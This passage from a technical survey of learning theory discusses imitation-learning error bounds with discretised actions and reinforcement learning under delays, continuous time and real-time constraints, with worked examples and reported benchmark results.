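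They do prove a general guarantee for better data. If the expert's states are spread out smoothly and the expert corrects disturbances, ordinary behaviour cloning is enough, even if the system is unstable on its own. Once the training error is small, the loss is at most proportional to $H$ times that error, plus a term for states that the data cover poorly. In the example, the learner could learn the right response from demonstrations that start with small random values of $p$.

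In experiments on a simulated version of the hard system, behaviour cloning did worse when controlling the system as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy, which turns noise into actions much as flow matching does, did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions in a row without a new observation. But random commands beat every learned policy, because the system is stable if left alone.

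Carrying out a block of actions without taking new observations helps for the same reason. The robot can't react wrongly to its own errors, and the system damps them. But the robot also can't react to unexpected events during the block, and Chen and colleagues found that blocks of moderate length worked best.

### Imitation with discretised actions

Action tokens bring back a finite set, and with it the chance of predicting the expert's token exactly. But the robot then carries out a standard action for that token, which differs from the expert's by up to some distance $\varepsilon_q$. More demonstrations don't remove this difference. Cao and Xie prove that for experts who act partly at random, the loss is at most of order

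$$H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}+H^2\varepsilon_q.$$

They assume that the system is stable and the policies' action probabilities change only gradually with the state. With 256 bins between −1 and 1, $\varepsilon_q$ is about 0.004. For one joint and $H = 50$ steps, $H^2\varepsilon_q$ is about 10 out of a possible 50, ignoring constants.

A deterministic expert switches abruptly from one bin to the next, so Cao and Xie use a weaker condition that ignores jumps of a few bin widths. Suppose action errors of size $r$ move the state by at most $gr$, and the expert's actions at two states a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $Lr$. Their condition holds if $Lg<1$, because an error then shrinks each time it passes from action to state and back. The loss from the bins then grows only in proportion to $H$. System 1 is far from satisfying $Lg<1$. A constant push of 0.01 eventually moves $p$ by 0.2, so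 $g$ is at least 20, and the expert's response to $p$ is at least 1.4 times as large as $p$, so $Lg$ is at least 28.

Learned tokenisers can fail even if the system is stable. Cao and Xie construct one whose average error on the expert's actions is tiny, but whose policy loses a fixed fraction of the total reward even with unlimited data. To fix this, they learn a model of the system, run the policy inside it, and have the robot carry out the resulting actions without observing the real system. If the model is accurate, the loss from the bins falls to order $H\varepsilon_q$, or about 0.2 in the example with 50 steps. They also prove that no learner in a broad class can do better in the worst case.

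Cao and Xie therefore recommend bins over learned tokenisers, especially for deterministic experts, and count FAST as a form of binning because it rounds wave coefficients. In the 2026 benchmarks, one learned tokeniser, NAT, did better than FAST on average, but the others did worse. The theorem shows that a learned tokeniser can fail badly, but it doesn't show that most do. Chen and colleagues address a similar weakness by training with altered tokens, so that an unexpected token doesn't produce a wildly different movement.

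## What if time is continuous or the environment does not wait?

In the model so far, the agent and the environment take turns, whether the agent picks its actions from bins or from a continuous range. Time is divided into cycles, each with one action and one percept, and the environment doesn't change while the agent decides what to do. Chess without a clock fits this description, but driving doesn't. *System-One RSI* (2026) describes a keyboard interface that also fits poorly. The environment keeps changing while the agent computes, an action takes effect about 200 milliseconds or more after the observation it is based on, and each action includes how long to hold the key down.

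Legg and Hutter remark that turn-taking is "not a serious restriction", but give no argument. The claim is mostly right, because the environment's rule can include both simultaneous moves and fixed delays.

### Simultaneous moves and fixed delays

In rock-paper-scissors, both players move at once. If the agent sends its move first, the environment could use it to choose the opponent's move. Hutter avoids this by withholding the action from the environment until the agent has received the percept. Formally, the percept doesn't depend on the latest action:

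$$\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}).$$

Later percepts may still depend on $a_t$. Because a percept includes the reward, the reward for a round has to come one cycle later, when the environment has both moves.

Delays work in a similar way. If an action takes $d$ cycles to have an effect, the next percept depends on $a_{t-d}$ and earlier actions. The history contains all of these, so this is still an ordinary environment, and the earlier theorems about best policies and prediction apply. In a Markov decision process, the modeller has to add the pending actions to the state. For a robot with ten rooms and four actions, one pending action gives 40 states and five give $10\times4^5=10{,}240$.

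Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, model thinking time as a delay of exactly one time step. While the agent chooses an action, the environment carries out the previous one. They prove that this setup is equivalent to turn-taking in an environment whose state includes the pending action. Conversely, a turn-based game fits into their real-time model if its state has one extra bit that shows whose turn it is.

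Learning can still be harder in the equivalent environment. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, did worse with the pending action than without it. Ramstedt and Pal suggest that this was because it had to learn that the environment would carry out the pending action, although the designers already knew this. Their own algorithm has this knowledge built in and did better than Soft Actor-Critic both with and without the delay.

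### When the agent decides how long to think

A fixed delay doesn't cover an agent that thinks longer about some decisions than others. We can still describe such an agent by making the cycles short enough, for example one frame of a video game. A program that is still computing sends a null action, as in Russell and Subramanian's model, and the environment responds as it would to any other action. Every program on a given computer then has a policy with a value, so Legg and Hutter are right as far as describing agents is concerned.

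When we look for the best agent, however, the optimal value is the highest value of any policy, including policies that no computer could carry out in time. Suppose two programs always choose the same chess moves, but one takes a second and the other an hour. They have the same policy in ordinary chess but very different policies in speed chess. An optimality theorem that leaves out computing time gives no reason to prefer the faster program.

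AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI, solves only part of this problem. It stops any candidate program that doesn't finish within time $t$ and substitutes an arbitrary action. But AIXI*tl* itself needs time of order $2^l\,t$ per cycle for programs of up to $l$ bits, and the environment has to wait that long for each action. With $t$ equal to one millisecond and $l=100$, the wait is about $4\times10^{19}$ years.

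### What happens as the cycles get shorter?

Shorter cycles let an agent react sooner, but they also make single actions matter less. Suppose a cart on a long track earns $x$ units of reward per second at position $x$, in metres, and can drive left or right at one metre per second. Rewards one second ahead count $\gamma=1/e\approx0.37$ as much as immediate ones. The best policy is always to drive right, and its value is $V(x)=x+1$. (This leaves out the earlier factor $1-\gamma$.)

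If the cart drives left for one step of $\delta$ seconds and then right forever, it stays $2\delta$ metres behind where it would have been had it driven right from the start, which lowers its value by about $2\delta$. Driving right therefore has an advantage of 2 per second, or about 0.2 per step at 10 steps per second and 0.002 at 1,000. A learner whose value estimates are off by 0.05 can tell which action is better in the first case, but not in the second.

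For the general case, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward per second in state $s$ under action $a$, and let $F(s,a)$ be the speed and direction in which the state changes. Holding $a$ for one step and then following the policy has value

$$Q_\delta(s,a)\approx r(s,a)\,\delta+\gamma^{\delta}\,V\big(s+F(s,a)\,\delta\big).$$

For small $\delta$, $\gamma^\delta$ is about $1+\delta\ln\gamma$, and the value of the new state is about $V(s)+\delta\,\nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a)$. The gradient $\nabla V$ contains the slope of the value in each direction. Multiplying out and dropping terms in $\delta^2$ gives

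$$Q_\delta(s,a)\approx V(s)+\delta\,A(s,a),\qquad A(s,a)=r(s,a)+\nabla V(s)\cdot F(s,a)+\ln\gamma\;V(s).$$

As $\delta$ goes to 0, $Q_\delta(s,a)$ approaches $V(s)$ for every action, so it no longer shows which action is best. The advantage $A(s,a)$ still does. For the cart, the advantage is $x\pm1-(x+1)$, which is 0 for driving right and −2 for driving left.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove this collapse for smooth, deterministic environments, building on Leemon Baird's 1994 work. To avoid it, they learn $V$ and $A$ with separate functions and combine them as $V+\delta A$. The learner then estimates an advantage of 2 per second whatever the length of a step. They fix the advantage of the policy's own action at 0 to make the split unique.

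Other parts of the learning algorithm also need to change:

- **Discount.** As with actions split into bits, the discount per step has to change with the number of steps, here to $\gamma^\delta$. With a constant 0.99, the agent would plan about ten seconds ahead at 10 steps per second but only a tenth of a second at 1,000.
- **Exploration.** If the cart picks a random direction at every step, its typical distance from the start after one second is 0.32 metres at 10 steps per second and 0.03 metres at 1,000, because the choices cancel out. Tallec and colleagues use random disturbances that change gradually, so the cart keeps going one way for a while.
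- **Learning rate.** Each update must shrink in proportion to $\delta$. With larger updates, the learned parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time.

### Testing the remedy

Tallec and colleagues compared their method with DDPG, a neural-network version of Silver's 2014 method, on five simulated control tasks, with five runs per setting. They also gave DDPG the corrected discount, so short-sightedness can't explain its failures.

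| Task | DDPG as steps get shorter | Separate value and advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | results become more variable | robust |
| Two-legged walker | results change with the step | robust |
| Ant (four legs) | gets worse | robust |
| Half-cheetah | gets worse | not clearly robust |
| Cart with a pole | too noisy to interpret | too noisy to interpret |

The half-cheetah can also move on its head or its back. Tallec and colleagues suspect that the value jumps between states that lead to different ways of moving, which would violate the smoothness assumption in their proofs.

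Rescaling doesn't remove noise from the data. In environments with continuous random disturbances, the variance of the learning signal grows roughly in proportion to $1/\delta$, so single steps become less informative. In 2022, Yanwei Jia and Xun Yu Zhou extended the theory to these environments. They call the rate of advantage the "little q-function" and show how to learn it in a framework that doesn't depend on the time step.

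### An equation without cycles

If the agent always takes the best action, the highest advantage in every state is 0. Writing this out gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation:

$$-\ln\gamma\;V^*(s)=\max_{a}\big[\,r(s,a)+\nabla V^*(s)\cdot F(s,a)\,\big].$$

Discounting reduces the value of future rewards at the rate $-\ln\gamma$, which is 1 per second for the cart. The left-hand side is therefore the value the agent loses per second because its future rewards are delayed. On the right, $r(s,a)$ is the reward it earns per second, and $\nabla V^*(s)\cdot F(s,a)$ is how fast the value of its state rises as it moves. Under the best action, these two gains add up to the loss. For the cart, the equation is $x+1=x+\max(1,-1)$. Random disturbances add a term with second derivatives of $V^*$.

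Most parts of the history-based model have a counterpart:

| In cycles | In continuous time |
|---|---|
| history | path of all percepts and actions up to now |
| policy | rule that gives the action at every moment |
| probabilities of the next percept | differential equation, with noise if the environment is random |
| discounted sum of rewards | discounted integral of the reward rate |
| Bellman equation | Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation |
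| value of one action | advantage per second |
| chain rule for the probability of a history | no product of single steps; probabilities of sets of paths |

In the model with cycles, a complete history can always serve as the state. In continuous time, however, a history is a whole curve, and the gradient in the equation has no simple meaning for a curve. The equation in this form therefore applies only to environments whose state is a list of numbers.

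In continuous time, there may also be no path of actions and percepts that satisfies both the policy and the environment. Suppose the percept shows the agent's current action, 0 or 1, and the policy is to do the opposite of what the percept shows. With cycles, the agent alternates between 0 and 1. In continuous time without delay, the action would have to differ from itself at every moment. The chain rule rules out such conflicts in the model with cycles, but ruling them out in continuous time requires extra conditions, such as smoothness or a short delay.

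### When does a task need quick reactions?

Physical agents do have a delay, because computing an action takes time. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) proposes a formal test for whether this delay makes a task real-time. One condition is that knowing only its own past actions and the time is not always enough for an agent to choose the best action. Pressing a key once per second fails this condition, since the agent needs only a clock. Another condition is that, in some situation, waiting makes an action less useful even though success is still possible. Chess without a clock fails this condition because a move is just as useful after a wait.

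*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward an agent loses in such tasks into three parts. The agent loses some while learning, some when it has no action ready and the environment uses a default action, and some because its actions respond to old information.

Suppose a game advances every 0.1 seconds and a model needs one second per action. If the model starts on the next action only after finishing the last, the game uses the default in nine of every ten frames. In the worst case, where the default is always a bad choice, the loss per second persists however much the agent learns. Ten copies of the model that start 0.1 seconds apart can supply an action for every frame. This removes the loss from missing actions, but each action is still based on a frame that is one second old.

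The loss from acting on old information depends on how predictable the environment is. Let $p$ be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation, and let $n$ be the number of frames that pass during one computation. In the worst case, the loss per action is at least of order $1-p^n$. For $n=10$, $1-p^n$ is 0 if the environment is deterministic, about 0.10 for $p=0.99$ and about 0.65 for $p=0.9$. More copies don't reduce this loss. Riemer and colleagues report that staggering let them use models several orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could in real-time versions of Pokémon and Tetris.

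### Learning when to think

Riemer and colleagues leave agents that vary their thinking time to future work. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent choose how long to think. In three of their five games, the agent plans for one to four frames while a fast network supplies provisional actions. In the other two, the board does not change while the agent plans, but the agent's clock runs down. A small network sets the planning time and takes almost no time to run.

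Adding a pending action to the state is awkward here, because the delay varies and the agent keeps acting while it plans. Muppidi and colleagues instead treat "plan for $k$ frames" as a single long action and discount what follows by $\gamma^k$. The agent and environment then take turns again, in cycles of different lengths.

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Learned planning time |
|---|---|---|
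| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every version gets the same amount of search per frame on average, so the gain comes from searching at better moments. In Pac-Man, the agent reacts at once when a ghost is near and plans longest when the ghosts are far away. In Tetris, it reacts at once on an almost empty board and plans longer on a crowded one. The planner has a perfect simulator of each game, so it can predict the state of the game when its plan is ready, but a robot would first have to learn such a model of the world.

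### Language models that expect the world to wait

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to play Frogger and Snake, using only games that waited for it to act. They then tested it on games that advanced without waiting, with time measured in tokens. When the games advanced every 50 tokens instead of every 400, the model lost at least 97% of its reward because most of its reasoning ended too late.

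They then changed the training in three steps. The table shows the average reward in Snake on tasks the model had trained on and on a new one.

| Training | Trained tasks, 200 tokens per frame | Trained tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the game waits | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| the game moves on | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| also: new frames arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
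| also: the game speeds up during training | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The second change departs furthest from turn-taking, since the model receives several percepts before it chooses an action. It helps most when the game is slow enough for the model to use the new frames. Speed did not affect an agent that acted without reasoning, but even at the highest speed that agent did no better than Schneider and colleagues' model.

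The experiment covers one small model and two simple games, and counting tokens leaves out differences between computers. The collapse is therefore evidence about the effects of training in an environment that waits. The last row shows that the same model can learn to handle much of the time pressure.
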